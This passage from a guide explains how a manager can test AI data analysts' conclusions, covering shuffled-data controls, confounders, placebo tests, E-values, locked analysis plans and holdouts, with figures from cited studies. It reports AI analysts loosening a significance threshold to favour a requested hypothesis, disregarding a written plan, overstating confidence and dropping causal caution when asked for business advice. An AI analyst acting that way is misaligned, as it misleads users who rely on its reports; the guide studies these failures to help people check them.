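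| Share of "yes" answers | Nothing to find | Real predictor | Nothing to find, 5% rule | Real predictor, 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% | 3% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 59% | 0% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 71% | 1% | 15% |

A conventional statistical test, corrected for the number of predictors, gave 8% and 56% on the same two sets of data. The rule raised Λ for a "yes" from Opus from about 2.2 (74 ÷ 34) to roughly 15, although the second figure depends on only three false positives. The rule made a "yes" much more informative, but it also made the analysts miss more real effects. Sol found only 6% of the real predictors under the rule, so a "no" from Sol was very weak evidence against a real effect.

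The false-positive rate also depends on the task. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* reports a 7.5% false-positive rate across 11 models for the first analysis of a randomised experiment, chosen before the model saw any results. When Gunsilius and colleagues asked four agents for a compelling finding, the rate ranged from 54% to 98%. A published error rate is therefore a poor substitute for a test on the manager's own question and data.

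### Testing whether the answer came from the data

An AI analyst may say that webinars reduce cancellations because it learned from its training data that they usually do. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* tested for this with 18 biology questions that had a fixed set of answers. Claude models got 95% right with the data and 83% right without any data. When the researchers edited the data to support a different answer, the models changed their answer only 61% of the time. In one run, the researchers deleted the gene that identifies a cell type. The agent noticed that the gene was missing but still chose that cell type as "the only option left".

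The researchers then replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. The share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%, which suggests that familiar names had made runs less likely to follow the data. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) found a similar effect when language models predicted numbers from a few examples. In four of the five models, the variable names acted like an initial belief whose influence shrank as more examples contradicted it.

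The name of an exposure can also affect an AI agent's causal analysis. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four agents simulated medical records and asked whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The numbers were the same each time, but Yang called the exposure alcohol, "exposure X" or COVID-19 vaccination. The agents were most likely to find a harmful effect for alcohol and least likely for vaccination, in line with their prior beliefs. Some agents also ran more analyses or chose different specifications depending on the name.

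The manager can rename the columns and ask the question again, but a changed answer does not necessarily indicate a fault. An analyst can infer from the name "account size before the webinar" that the column could be a confounder, but cannot infer this from "column 4". Yang also notes that prior knowledge can improve an answer. However, the user may not know which beliefs influenced the answer.

Tests with leading statements have given mixed results. In the experiment by Rewolinski and colleagues, the five changes, including both leading statements, accounted for only about 2.5% of the variation in scores on the real data. Liu found a much bigger effect from one sentence about earlier research. The share of "yes" answers was 32% with a sceptical sentence and 61% with an optimistic one for Opus, and 34% and 87% for Terra. One possible reason for the difference between the studies is that Rewolinski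 and colleagues told the agent to base its score on statistical significance, while Liu left the standard of evidence to the agents.

### Why stated confidence is a poor guide

Asking the AI analyst how sure it is would take much less work. Rewolinski and colleagues tested this by having a second instance of GPT-5.2-Codex review the code and conclusion of each analysis and predict how many of 100 slightly different analyses would score higher. The correlation between its predictions and the actual share of higher scores (1 would mean a perfect ranking) was 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on null data, where a warning would have been most useful. Most predictions fell between 30 and 70 whatever the true figure was.

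Liu asked the analysts for the probability that their forecasts would beat the average. When the commercial models answered "yes", they gave average probabilities of 59–69%, but their forecasts did so only 35–48% of the time. The size of that gap depends partly on how many of the simulated series had nothing to predict. The probabilities also added little to the "yes" or "no" answers in predicting which forecasts would succeed.

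Overconfidence appears outside data analysis too. In question-answering tests reported in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six companies gave confidence ratings of at least 80% for 72% of their wrong answers. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that a model's stated confidence reflects its commitment to an answer more than whether the answer is right.

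The manager could ask a more specific question, which may work better: "Do these data support that answer, or does it depend on general knowledge?" In the biology tests, the agents also had to state whether the data supported their answer. After the researchers reversed the evidence, the agents claimed full support from the data in 84% of the runs where they followed the new evidence, compared with 13% of the runs where they kept the old answer.

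### A version for a spreadsheet

The manager can run a small version of the null-data test without writing code.

1. Copy the cancellation column to a blank sheet and put a column of random numbers beside it.
2. Sort those two columns by the random numbers, then paste the cancellations back into a copy of the customer list. Sorting the whole list would not work, because each customer would keep their own outcome.
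3. Upload the copy to a new chat and ask exactly the same question as before.
4. Repeat with a new shuffle each time, run the real list equally often, and compare the estimates and verdicts.

Each run needs a new shuffle because about one shuffle in 20 will contain a significant association by luck, and every run on that file might find it. Any other column that reveals who cancelled, such as the cancellation date, must be shuffled with the cancellation column or removed. The file name should not reveal that the data is a test. While developing their biology tests, the researchers found that one agent had detected an edit from a file name hidden inside a compressed file.

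Ten shuffles are usually enough to expose a high false-positive rate. An AI analyst that wrongly says "yes" 34% of the time, as Opus did without the 5% rule, has a 98% chance of doing so at least once in ten shuffles. But ten correct answers don't prove that the analyst is reliable, since they are still compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 26%.

If the manager found the original result only after several follow-up questions, asking a single question about the shuffled list is too easy a test. Kamitani and Shirakawa say a control must go through the whole analysis, including the selection of what to report. The manager would have to question the shuffled list just as persistently, choosing each follow-up based on the last answer.

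The manager can also test whether the AI analyst detects a real effect. In a shuffled list, about 190 of the 1,000 attenders will have cancelled. Changing 100 of those to "stayed" lowers the attenders' cancellation rate from about 19% to 9%. An analyst that finds no effect in the altered list would probably miss a 10-point effect in the real list.

### Why a confounder can pass both checks

Suppose account size explains the whole webinar gap, and an AI analyst compares cancellation rates without adjusting for it. On the real list, the analyst finds 14% against 24% in every run and answers "yes". After a shuffle, both groups cancel at about 19%, and the gap is within 3.5 points of zero 95% of the time, so the analyst nearly always answers "no". The claim passes both checks even though the webinar had no effect.

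This happens because shuffling the cancellations breaks their link with account size as well as with attendance. In the shuffled list, nothing predicts cancellation, whereas in a world where only the webinar has no effect, account size still would. Rewolinski and colleagues introduced null data to catch conclusions that are stable but biased, and the test catches an analyst that always answers "yes". But it cannot distinguish an effect from a confounded association, because both are real patterns in the data. *TruthInsightBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that make scientific discoveries, gives separate credit for running a no-signal control and for testing a competing explanation.

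A more careful shuffle can keep a known confounder in place. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (2026), which studied companies' actions, swapped histories only between companies with similar levels of activity. The manager could shuffle cancellations separately within the large accounts and within the small ones. Large accounts would still cancel at 10% and small accounts at 30%. Because most attenders are large accounts, the gap would stay at around 10 points (between about 7 and 13 in 95% of shuffles). An AI analyst that ignores account size would say "yes" to this null list as well and fail the Overlap check.

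Shuffling within groups works only for confounders in the customer list, and it gives the wrong answer if account size is a mediator. If the webinar made accounts grow and growth prevented cancellations, shuffling within each size group leaves that effect in data that is supposed to contain none. A correct "yes" from the analyst would then look like a response to noise. To choose the right shuffle, the manager therefore has to know whether the accounts were already large before the webinar.

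## Whether the data can support a causal reading

Suppose the customer list has no column for account size. The manager could vary the outcome, the handling of blanks and the statistical model, and every specification would still show a reduction of about 10 points. Ten new chats would give the same result, and so would models from different companies. If account size explains the reduction, all of these results are wrong because none of them adjusts for it. A multiverse analysis covers only the choices the data make possible, so it can't include a specification that adjusts for a missing column.

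Ashton describes robustness checks that test "the wrong dimension". An AI analyst might show that an effect holds in both a linear and a logistic model, even though nobody has checked whether the two groups were on similar trends before the programme began. Such robustness checks make a report more convincing without testing the assumption it depends on.

Causal analysis has two steps. The first is identification, which means working out whether the effect can be determined from the data at all, given how the data arose. The effect is then calculated in the estimation step, which is the only one that more data helps with.

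### What licenses a causal reading

Random assignment is the strongest basis for a causal claim. If the company had drawn lots for places at the webinar, every account would have had the same chance of a place, whatever its size or other traits, including traits nobody recorded. Any difference in cancellations between winners and losers would then come from the webinar or from chance, and the confidence interval allows for chance. But this works only if the analyst compares everyone who won a place with everyone who didn't. If the analyst instead compares those who came with everyone else, the difference may also reflect which customers chose to come.

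In a natural experiment, nobody ran a trial, but something other than the customers' choices determined who got the treatment, or when. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) defines three common designs, which the table applies to the webinar.

| Design | Webinar version | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental variable | An email invitation went to a random half of customers, but anyone could attend | The email affected cancellations only by getting people to attend |
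| Regression discontinuity | Only accounts with at least 50 users could attend | Accounts just above and just below 50 users were otherwise alike |
| Difference-in-differences | The company ran the webinar in the north but not in the south | Without the webinar, cancellations would have changed by the same amount in both regions |

For the first design, suppose that 60% of invited customers attended and 17% cancelled, while 20% of the others attended and 21% cancelled. The invitation raised attendance by 40 percentage points and lowered cancellations by 4. If the whole reduction came through attendance, and the email put nobody off attending, the webinar prevented 10 cancellations per 100 extra attenders (4 ÷ 40). This estimate is for customers who attended because of the email, and may not apply to those who would have attended anyway. If the email also mentioned a discount, the estimate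 would include the discount's effect.

Without either kind of experiment, a causal claim depends on the assumption that, among customers with the same recorded characteristics, attending was unrelated to how likely they already were to leave. This is called conditional exogeneity. An AI analyst that adjusts for account size and reports an effect relies on this assumption, even if the report doesn't mention it. The data cannot confirm the assumption, so someone has to defend it using knowledge of the business.

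### What to adjust for and what to leave alone

A causal diagram shows these assumptions with an arrow from each cause to its effect. A missing arrow is also an assumption, because it means one thing does not directly affect the other.

| Diagram | Role of the middle variable | Adjust to find the whole effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance ← account size → cancellation | Confounder | Yes |
| Attendance → account size → cancellation | Mediator | No |
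| Attendance → feedback form ← cancellation | Collider | No |

A collider is a variable that two other variables both influence. Adjusting for it, or keeping only the records with one value of it, can create an association between those two variables where none existed. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two unrelated diseases that can each put someone in hospital. Among hospital patients, those without the first disease are more likely to have the second, because something else must have put them in hospital. Fatigue was a collider in Del Giudice and Gangestad's simulation of inflammation and depression.

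Suppose the webinar has no effect, and 200 of the 1,000 attenders and 200 of the 1,000 non-attenders cancel. The company sends everyone a feedback form. Half of the customers who attended or cancelled return it, but only a tenth of the rest do. Among attenders, 100 who cancelled and 400 who stayed return the form, so 20% of respondents cancelled. Among non-attenders, 100 who cancelled and 80 who stayed return it, so 56% cancelled. An AI analyst that dropped customers without a feedback score, as a routine way to handle missing data, would conclude that the webinar cut the cancellation rate by 36 percentage points.

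To draw the diagram, the manager can ask what might have influenced each column and what that column might have influenced. An AI analyst can produce a first draft, but the manager has to check the arrows. The diagram also needs to include important causes that have no column, such as a customer's enthusiasm for the product. If enthusiasm affects both attendance and cancellation, adjusting for account size is not enough.

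### Four questions about the setting

Non-experts may be unable to review a regression, but they often know how the data came about.

*Who decided who got the treatment?* If customers chose for themselves, the keenest probably attended, which makes the webinar look more effective than it was. If account managers invited customers they were worried about losing, the webinar looks less effective than it was, and could even appear to increase cancellations.

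A column's name may not reveal whether its values were recorded before the treatment. Many systems overwrite a field such as "customer health score" every night, so if the treatment was a webinar, a spreadsheet exported today contains values from after it. The same column can also mean different things for different groups. In an invented example from Ashton, an AI assistant compares pay after a merger by matching people on job title. The groups look well matched, but a "Senior Analyst" at one company does the work of a "Manager" at the other.

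*Who is missing, or should not be there?* Customers who left before the webinar could not have attended it. Suppose 100 of the 240 non-attenders who cancelled did so before the webinar. Removing them leaves 140 cancellations among 900 non-attenders, or 15.6%, and shrinks the gap with attenders from 10 percentage points to 1.6. Checking the cancellation dates would reveal this mistake, but adjusting for account size would not.

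*What else changed at the time?* Ashton imagines a state evaluating a reading programme that 30 school districts adopted in 2023. The AI's analysis shows a significant jump in scores and includes all the usual diagnostics. But the state also introduced a new reading test that year, with a different scale and pass mark, so the jump reflects the change of test. Someone who worked in the schools would know this, but the AI might have only a column of scores. In the webinar example, the manager might remember a price rise or a competitor's closure.

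### Placebo outcomes and placebo dates

A placebo outcome is something the treatment could not have affected but a suspected confounder could have. If the treatment appears to affect it, the groups probably differed in some other way.

The manager could compare how often attenders and non-attenders paid late in the year before the webinar. Suppose 4% of large accounts and 14% of small ones had paid an invoice late that year. If the attenders were already mostly large accounts, about 6% of them would have paid late, compared with 11% of non-attenders. The webinar cannot have caused that gap, so the raw comparison of cancellations is also suspect. Adjusting for account size removes the gap in late payment, which supports treating size as a confounder. If the groups had instead started out alike and the webinar had made accounts grow, their earlier payment records should be similar.

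Unlike shuffling the whole cancellation column, a placebo outcome can therefore reveal a confounder.

A placebo date is a pretend start date before the real one. It works for the comparison between regions. In this invented example, the north had its webinar at the start of June.

| Cancellation rate | December–February | March–May | June–August |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| South | 8% | 8% | 8% |

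From spring to summer, cancellations fell by 2 points in the north and stayed the same in the south, so difference-in-differences gives a reduction of 2 points. But using a placebo date for the webinar, the start of March, gives the same reduction. Cancellations in the north were already falling, and there is no sign in the table that the webinar sped this up. A placebo date would not work for comparing attenders with non-attenders, because everyone who attended in June must still have been a customer in May.

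Researchers can also use a placebo treatment. *The association of herpes zoster and influenza vaccinations* uses British medical records to examine whether shingles vaccination is linked to a lower risk of dementia, then repeats the analysis with flu vaccination instead. If people who accept vaccines are generally healthier or more careful, flu vaccination might show a similar link. The comparison is clearest if flu vaccination has no effect on dementia.

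Passing a placebo test is weaker evidence than failing one. Enthusiasm for the product might affect cancellations but not late payments, in which case the test would miss it. A small sample can also hide a gap, so the manager should look at the placebo estimate's confidence interval as well as its significance. The manager should choose the placebo before seeing any results, because an AI analyst asked for a reassuring one can probably find it.

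### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain a result. *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios* (Leppälä, 2023) traces the idea to a 1959 paper by Cornfield and colleagues. The statistician Ronald Fisher had argued that smoking might not cause lung cancer. Cornfield and colleagues showed that a confounder can fully explain an association only if it is at least as strongly related to both the supposed cause and the outcome as those two are to each other.

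VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, use a more exact limit. It starts with the risk ratio, or RR, which is one group's rate divided by the other's. In the webinar data, non-attenders cancelled 24 ÷ 14 = 1.71 times as often as attenders. The bounding factor B is the most by which a confounder could have inflated that ratio:

B = (a × b) ÷ (a + b − 1)

Here *a* measures how unevenly the confounder is spread between the groups, and *b* measures how much it changes the risk of the outcome. For account size, small accounts make up 70% of non-attenders and 20% of attenders, so *a* is 3.5. Small accounts cancel at 30% and large ones at 10%, so *b* is 3. This gives

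B = (3.5 × 3) ÷ (3.5 + 3 − 1) = 1.91

Because 1.91 is more than 1.71, account size is strong enough to explain the whole gap. B is a maximum, so passing this threshold shows only that a confounder could explain a result. In this table, account size does explain the gap, because the gap disappears within each size group.

For a confounder nobody has measured, *a* and *b* are unknown. The E-value is the strength it would need if both were equal. Setting a = b = E and B = RR gives E² ÷ (2E − 1) = RR, and solving for E gives

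E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For the webinar, this is 1.714 + √(1.714 × 0.714) = 2.82. A hidden confounder would need ratios of at least 2.82 with both attendance and cancellation to explain the gap. If one ratio were smaller, the other would have to be larger. For example, a confounder twice as common among non-attenders would have to multiply the risk of cancelling by 6.

VanderWeele and Ding recommend also calculating the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearer to "no effect". For ratios below 1, which indicate a lower risk, the first step is to divide 1 by the ratio. The table compares three of their examples with the webinar.

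| Association | Ratio (95% interval) | E-value | E-value for the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula feeding only, compared with exclusive breastfeeding, and infant death from respiratory infection | 3.9 (1.8–8.7) | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| Breastfeeding and childhood leukaemia | 0.80 (0.71–0.91) | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Breastfeeding and the mother's ovarian cancer | 0.5 (0.3–0.8) | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Missing the webinar and cancelling | 1.71 (1.42–2.07) | 2.8 | 2.2 |

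The study of respiratory deaths adjusted for income and education but not for smoking. If smoking multiplied the risk of death by 4 and were twice as common among mothers who did not breastfeed, B would be 1.6. Dividing 3.9 by 1.6 leaves a ratio of 2.4, so confounding by smoking of that strength could not fully explain the result.

A small p-value does not guarantee a large E-value. The leukaemia result has a smaller p-value than the ovarian cancer result (below 0.001 versus 0.006), but a weaker confounder could explain it. The raw webinar gap also has a tiny p-value, yet one ordinary column can account for it.

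No E-value is large enough to prove causation. The manager can judge 2.82 by comparing it with the strongest confounders they know about, and account size exceeds it on both ratios. To explain away the result, a hidden confounder would need this strength over and above the variables the analysis has already adjusted for. The E-value does not account for bias from missing customers or poor measurement. It is also 2.82 whether account size is a confounder or a mediator, so it can't replace the causal diagram.

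AI analysts often report odds ratios, which can give misleading E-values. The odds of cancelling are the number of people who cancelled divided by the number who stayed. The webinar's odds ratio is 1.94, and putting that into the E-value formula gives 3.3, which makes the result look more robust than it is. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends using the square root of the odds ratio when at least 15% of people have the outcome, as they do here. That gives an E-value of 2.1. When the two percentages are available, it is better to calculate the risk ratio from them.

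### How well AI analysts handle causal questions

Older models often failed at this. Du and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o4-mini, on CausalPitfalls, their benchmark of 75 questions on simulated data. In a separate demonstration, they gave three models data on a drink called either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". The name had no effect on health, and in the data the drink was sometimes beneficial and sometimes harmful.

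| Name and true effect | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthPlus, beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial |
| UltraSugar, beneficial | Harmful | Harmful | Beneficial |
| HealthPlus, harmful | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial |
| UltraSugar, harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Beneficial |

In all four cases, GPT-4o and Gemini gave the answer the name suggested, while Claude answered that the drink was beneficial. Each model was right in two cases, which is no better than guessing.

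On the main benchmark, o4-mini, the best model that could run code, scored 43% on average. It scored 57% on questions that gave the most guidance, such as which confounder to adjust for, but 33% on questions that asked only about the effect, as the manager's question about the webinar does.

Sawarni and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.3, on 174 questions from published research and textbooks. It chose the right type of design for 81% of them, but got every part of the specification right for only 38%. It left out necessary controls in 42 cases and included harmful ones, such as mediators, in 10. In 24 cases it assumed the data came from a randomised trial although the description did not say assignment was random, apparently because the question used the word "assignment".

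The 38% figure understates GPT-5.3's performance. All 24 cases that the model mistook for randomised trials came from textbook versions of one study of home visits to infants. The model adjusted for nothing in those cases, so they probably account for more than half of the missing controls. In another 28 cases, the model recognised a regression discontinuity but mislabelled the estimand. Its estimate fell within the reference confidence interval 83% of the time, so an AI analyst can calculate a reasonable number without correctly stating what would make it causal.

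The newest models are better at reasoning about causes when someone describes the situation to them. By October 2026, *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) had tested twelve models on simulated data accompanied by stories about what influenced what. In one story, a subsidy and the soil both influence whether farmers irrigate, and the soil also affects erosion but does not appear in the data. All twelve models almost always turned such stories into correct causal diagrams.

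The models differed more in recognising when the data could not answer the question. On tasks that resembled real research, GPT-6 Astra declined to answer almost exactly when it should have. Several other models gave an answer to about half of the unanswerable questions. The most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect could be estimated when it couldn't, usually because the story contained an instrument like the farmers' subsidy. An instrument can reveal the effect on people whose behaviour it changes, but estimating the average effect on everyone requires further assumptions. All the models also gave confidence intervals that were too narrow.

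Models do less well when they have to find the hidden causes themselves. *CausalGame* (2026) tested 30 models in 14 simulated investigations and found that correlations consistently misled them. Their main weakness was reasoning about hidden confounders, selection bias and measurement error. In *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026), AI agents had to design their own experiments. Poor experimental design, rather than faulty conclusions, caused 94% of the traceable errors in the simpler setting and 85% in the harder one.

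The manager's customer list has no accompanying story, so the manager should write a paragraph explaining who chose to attend, when the company recorded each column, and what the list leaves out. This would make the AI analyst's task closer to those in *CausalDS*. The manager can then ask whether the data can identify the effect, and request an estimate only if the answer is yes.

### Causal wording that outruns the evidence

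A report's wording often implies more than the analysis can support. "Attenders cancelled less often" describes the data, while "the webinar reduced cancellations" is a causal claim. "Drove", "boosted", "impact" and "thanks to" also imply causation, but less obviously. A report can also use careful verbs and then recommend an action that makes sense only if the relation is causal, as in "Attendance is associated with lower cancellation, so we should run more webinars."

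An AI analyst's caution about causation seems to depend on what the user asks it to write. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models six business scenarios in which a correlation did not justify a causal claim. In one, firms that adopted AI had lower labour costs, but they also differed from other firms in size and industry. One version of each request asked for an academic examination of causal relationships, and the other asked for management advice. The table shows how often the answers mentioned a specific problem, such as a confounder. The last column comes from a second experiment, which added the sentence "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships."

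| Model | Academic request | Management advice | Advice after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

Nearly all the cautious advice came from one scenario, in which the user asked "How should we judge this?" In the other five scenarios, the user asked for a recommendation or for help explaining one, and only one of 200 answers mentioned a specific problem.

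The academic request mentioned causal relationships, so the gap reflects more than the change from an academic to a business setting. Okumura also used Claude Opus 4.7 both as a test subject and as the judge of every answer, and checked only 50 of the judgements by hand. But judging errors are unlikely to explain such a large difference, and in the follow-up the models could usually identify the problems when asked.

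The follow-up takes little effort to use every time, but a cautious reply to it is weak evidence against a claim. None of the six scenarios had good evidence for causation, so the experiment did not test whether the same sentence would make a model doubt a sound randomised trial. Balani and Panda found that a request for harsh criticism did make a model doubt a clear effect. The manager should therefore look for a specific objection that they can check, such as "large accounts were more likely to attend", and give little weight to a general warning that correlation is not causation.

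AI analysts were more careful in a medical study published in September 2026. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 analyse records of treatment for an eye disease and write up the results like a research paper. Most of the 17 write-ups handled causal language well, and four warned against causal conclusions. One referred to an "independent treatment-level effect" of a drug, which comes close to a causal claim. Another concluded that one drug was better at restoring good vision, although the original study had found no such difference.

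A carefully worded write-up could still rest on an incorrect analysis. Wu and colleagues gave the AI analyst a detailed plan that said to leave the number of injections out of its statistical model and explained why, but the analyst included it. Patients receive injections throughout treatment, so the number can depend on how well the eye is doing. In four of the eight completed runs, the estimated link between starting vision and later good vision was weaker than in the original study, with a ratio of 1.22–1.26 instead of 1.43. Wu and colleagues still rated two of those four write-ups satisfactory for both interpretation and clinical advice.

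The manager can test the report's wording by asking whether each sentence would still be true if account size explained the whole gap. "Attenders cancelled 10 points less often" would still be true, but "The webinar saved 100 customers" would be false, as would any forecast of how many customers another webinar would save.

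## Plans, records and a checking routine

Most checks on an AI analyst begin after it has produced a result. A user can also settle the main analytic choices before anyone knows what result each would produce, and then keep a record of what the analyst did. Neither step requires statistical training.

### Fixing the plan before the results

Preregistration means committing publicly to hypotheses, methods and an analysis plan before collecting data. The manager's data already exist, so the manager can't strictly preregister the webinar question. Even a short written plan can still stop the AI analyst from choosing an analysis because of its result.

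| Part of the plan | Webinar example |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Change in the 90-day cancellation rate among customers who attended |
| Exclusions | Customers who left before the webinar, and nobody else |
| Controls | Account size on the day before the webinar, and nothing recorded later |
| Verdict rule | "Reduced cancellations" only if the whole 95% interval is above 2 points |
| Reporting | This result first, with any other analysis labelled exploratory |

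If an AI analyst has access to the whole customer list when it drafts the plan, the plan may depend on the results. The manager can prevent this by deleting the cancellation column, and any other column that reveals who left, before asking for a draft. After correcting the draft and saving a dated copy, the manager opens a new chat, uploads the full list and asks the analyst to run the plan exactly as written.

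Some research systems enforce the same separation. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) describes how AI agents running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 reanalysed 324 finance papers. The agents that rebuilt the data were not allowed to relate any outcome to the treatment, and one agent fixed the list of alternative specifications before any agent ran one.

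*CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for brain-imaging studies in which fixed rules decide whether the language model may report a finding. The model first writes a plan, and the software locks it before reading any outcome data. The software also computes a hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the plan. The rules cover the number of tests, measured differences between scanners or sites, sample size, agreement among alternative analyses, and replication in a second dataset.

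Wei and colleagues tested the system on 150 claims with deliberate flaws. It accepted at most 3% of them, compared with 23–38% for four other methods, two of which used language models as judges. The test favours the system, because each flaw breaks a requirement that one of its rules checks. The strictest version also withheld 59% of the claims that published research supports, although 87% of those had failed to replicate in the second dataset.

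Locking the plan is useful because an AI analyst may not follow its own plan. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Code, after being asked to favour the hypothesis, loosened its threshold to accept a p-value of 0.10. The manager should therefore compare the verdict with the saved plan, which takes a minute and requires no knowledge of statistics.

### The analysis contract

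A plan fixed in advance can still be wrong for the data. Ashton's "analysis contract" is meant to catch this with three conditions that the user completes before the AI runs anything.

The first is a list of what the method requires of the data, with each requirement marked as a stop, a flag or a branch. A stop means the user must find other data, change the method or drop the causal wording. A flag means the user must test how much the result depends on a doubtful assumption, and a branch leads to extra requirements for that design. Suppose the manager compares cancellations in the north, which had the webinar, with those in the south. Having no data from before the webinar might be a stop, and having only one quarter of it might be a flag. If regions held the webinar at different times, that would be a branch, because the usual method can then give a biased estimate.

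The second condition is to check the actual dataset against that list. For a comparison over time, Ashton considers a chart of each group's outcome, starting before the change, more important than anything else. If northern cancellations were already falling in spring, a manager can see from the chart that there is a problem, without running a regression.

The third condition covers the main analysis, what the user will report whatever happens, and which results would make the user distrust the answer. The manager might write, "If attenders were already less likely to pay late before the webinar, I will not treat the raw gap as an effect." The user also declares any stake in the outcome, because a manager whose bonus depends on the webinar needs more outside scrutiny than one who inherited it.

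Ashton sees two weaknesses. A user can still ask, "Does my data meet the assumptions?" and get a confident yes, because the question suggests the answer. Organisations that reward good news will also tend to treat inconvenient commitments as open to revision. Someone who doesn't report to the project's sponsor should therefore check the contract, and check it more thoroughly when more is at stake. Ashton has illustrated the contract with composite cases but has not tested it in the field.

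### How well preregistration works among researchers

Evidence from human researchers suggests that the detail of a plan matters more than registration itself. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined the distribution of 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals, because specification search tends to leave too many results just past the significance threshold. They found no meaningful difference between preregistered trials and the rest, but trials with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking. A likely reason, according to the published version, is that many registrations contain no analysis plan, or too little detail to constrain what researchers do once they have the data.

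This comparison is observational. Researchers who write complete plans may be more careful in other ways, so the plans may not explain the whole difference. Researchers also often depart from registered plans without disclosing it. The evidence is clearer for Registered Reports, in which reviewers assess the plan before the results exist.

There is more direct evidence that committing to a plan helps AI analysts. As mentioned earlier, models produced fewer false positives when they had to settle each analysis before seeing its data. But the immigration study showed that having a plan does not make analysts agree.

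### Holding back part of the data

A user who wants to explore freely can set some of the data aside. The manager randomly splits the customer list in two, uploads one half and asks as many follow-up questions as they like. When a finding looks worth acting on, the manager writes it down as a plan and tests it once on the other half, the holdout. A pattern that arose by chance in the first half will usually be missing from the second. Accounts that belong to the same company should go in the same half, or the second half will partly repeat the first.

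Holding back half the list leaves 1,000 customers, which raises the standard error of the size-adjusted estimate from about 2 points to about 2.8. An effect then has to be about 5.5 points, instead of 3.9, to be significant. Holding data back doesn't remove confounding either, because the same misleading gap will appear in both halves.

In another experiment, Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to revise 215 brain-imaging claims that had failed their rules. With the most useful feedback, 70 revisions passed every rule on the data used for the search, but only 17% of the revisions tested on held-back data passed. Strict rules may explain part of that drop, since claims that had passed without revision passed again only 25% of the time.

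A holdout becomes less reliable with repeated use. *The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies data analysis in which each result suggests the next question. A companion paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, shows that an analyst who keeps consulting a holdout in this way can easily overfit to it.

An invented example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose the holdout has 400 customers, and an analyst uses it to test 100 meaningless traits, such as whether the account number is even. For each trait, the analyst learns only whether customers who have it cancelled slightly more or slightly less often. The typical correlation is about 0.04, which is negligible. The analyst then builds a risk score by adding a point for each trait linked to cancelling and subtracting a point for each trait linked to staying. Among the same 400 customers,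 the score will have a correlation of about 0.37 with cancelling and a p-value below one in a billion. Among new customers, the correlation will be zero. The strongest single trait would have had a correlation of only about 0.14, so most of the false correlation comes from combining the 100 results.

According to *The Generic Holdout*, the number of questions that n records can support grows exponentially with n if the analyst fixes every question in advance, but only in proportion to n if each question depends on earlier answers. With Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, the number in the second case grows in proportion to n².

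The Thresholdout algorithm reveals as little about the holdout as possible. The analyst calculates a figure on the open half of the data and submits it. If the holdout roughly agrees, the software returns the analyst's figure. If it disagrees, the software returns the holdout's figure with random noise added, and it can do this only a fixed number of times. Thresholdout needs a programmer, so a manager with a spreadsheet is better off testing one claim on the holdout and then treating the holdout as used.

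### When trial runs are cheap and private

A dated plan proves when someone filed it, but not that they hadn't already tried the analysis. The manager could run 50 specifications on Monday and file a plan on Tuesday for the one that worked. Researchers could always do this with existing data, but it used to take weeks. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that when extra runs are so easy, specification search can become routine and largely invisible.

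Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers commit to a model that nobody can have tried yet. Their four-step protocol is for research in which a language model labels data, for example by sorting customer complaints into types. A researcher can push these labels towards a preferred result by changing the prompt or settings.

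1. Develop the prompt, settings and analysis on current models.
2. Register all of them, with a precise rule for which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the first eligible model to come out.
4. Run the registered procedure on that model and report the result.

The test covered 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and 11 combinations of prompt and settings. In one task, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, and the correct answer was always no. In the other, they read food diaries for two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories, and the later day should have been chosen half the time. A combination counted as a successful hack if the model using it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or chose the later day at least 53% of the time.

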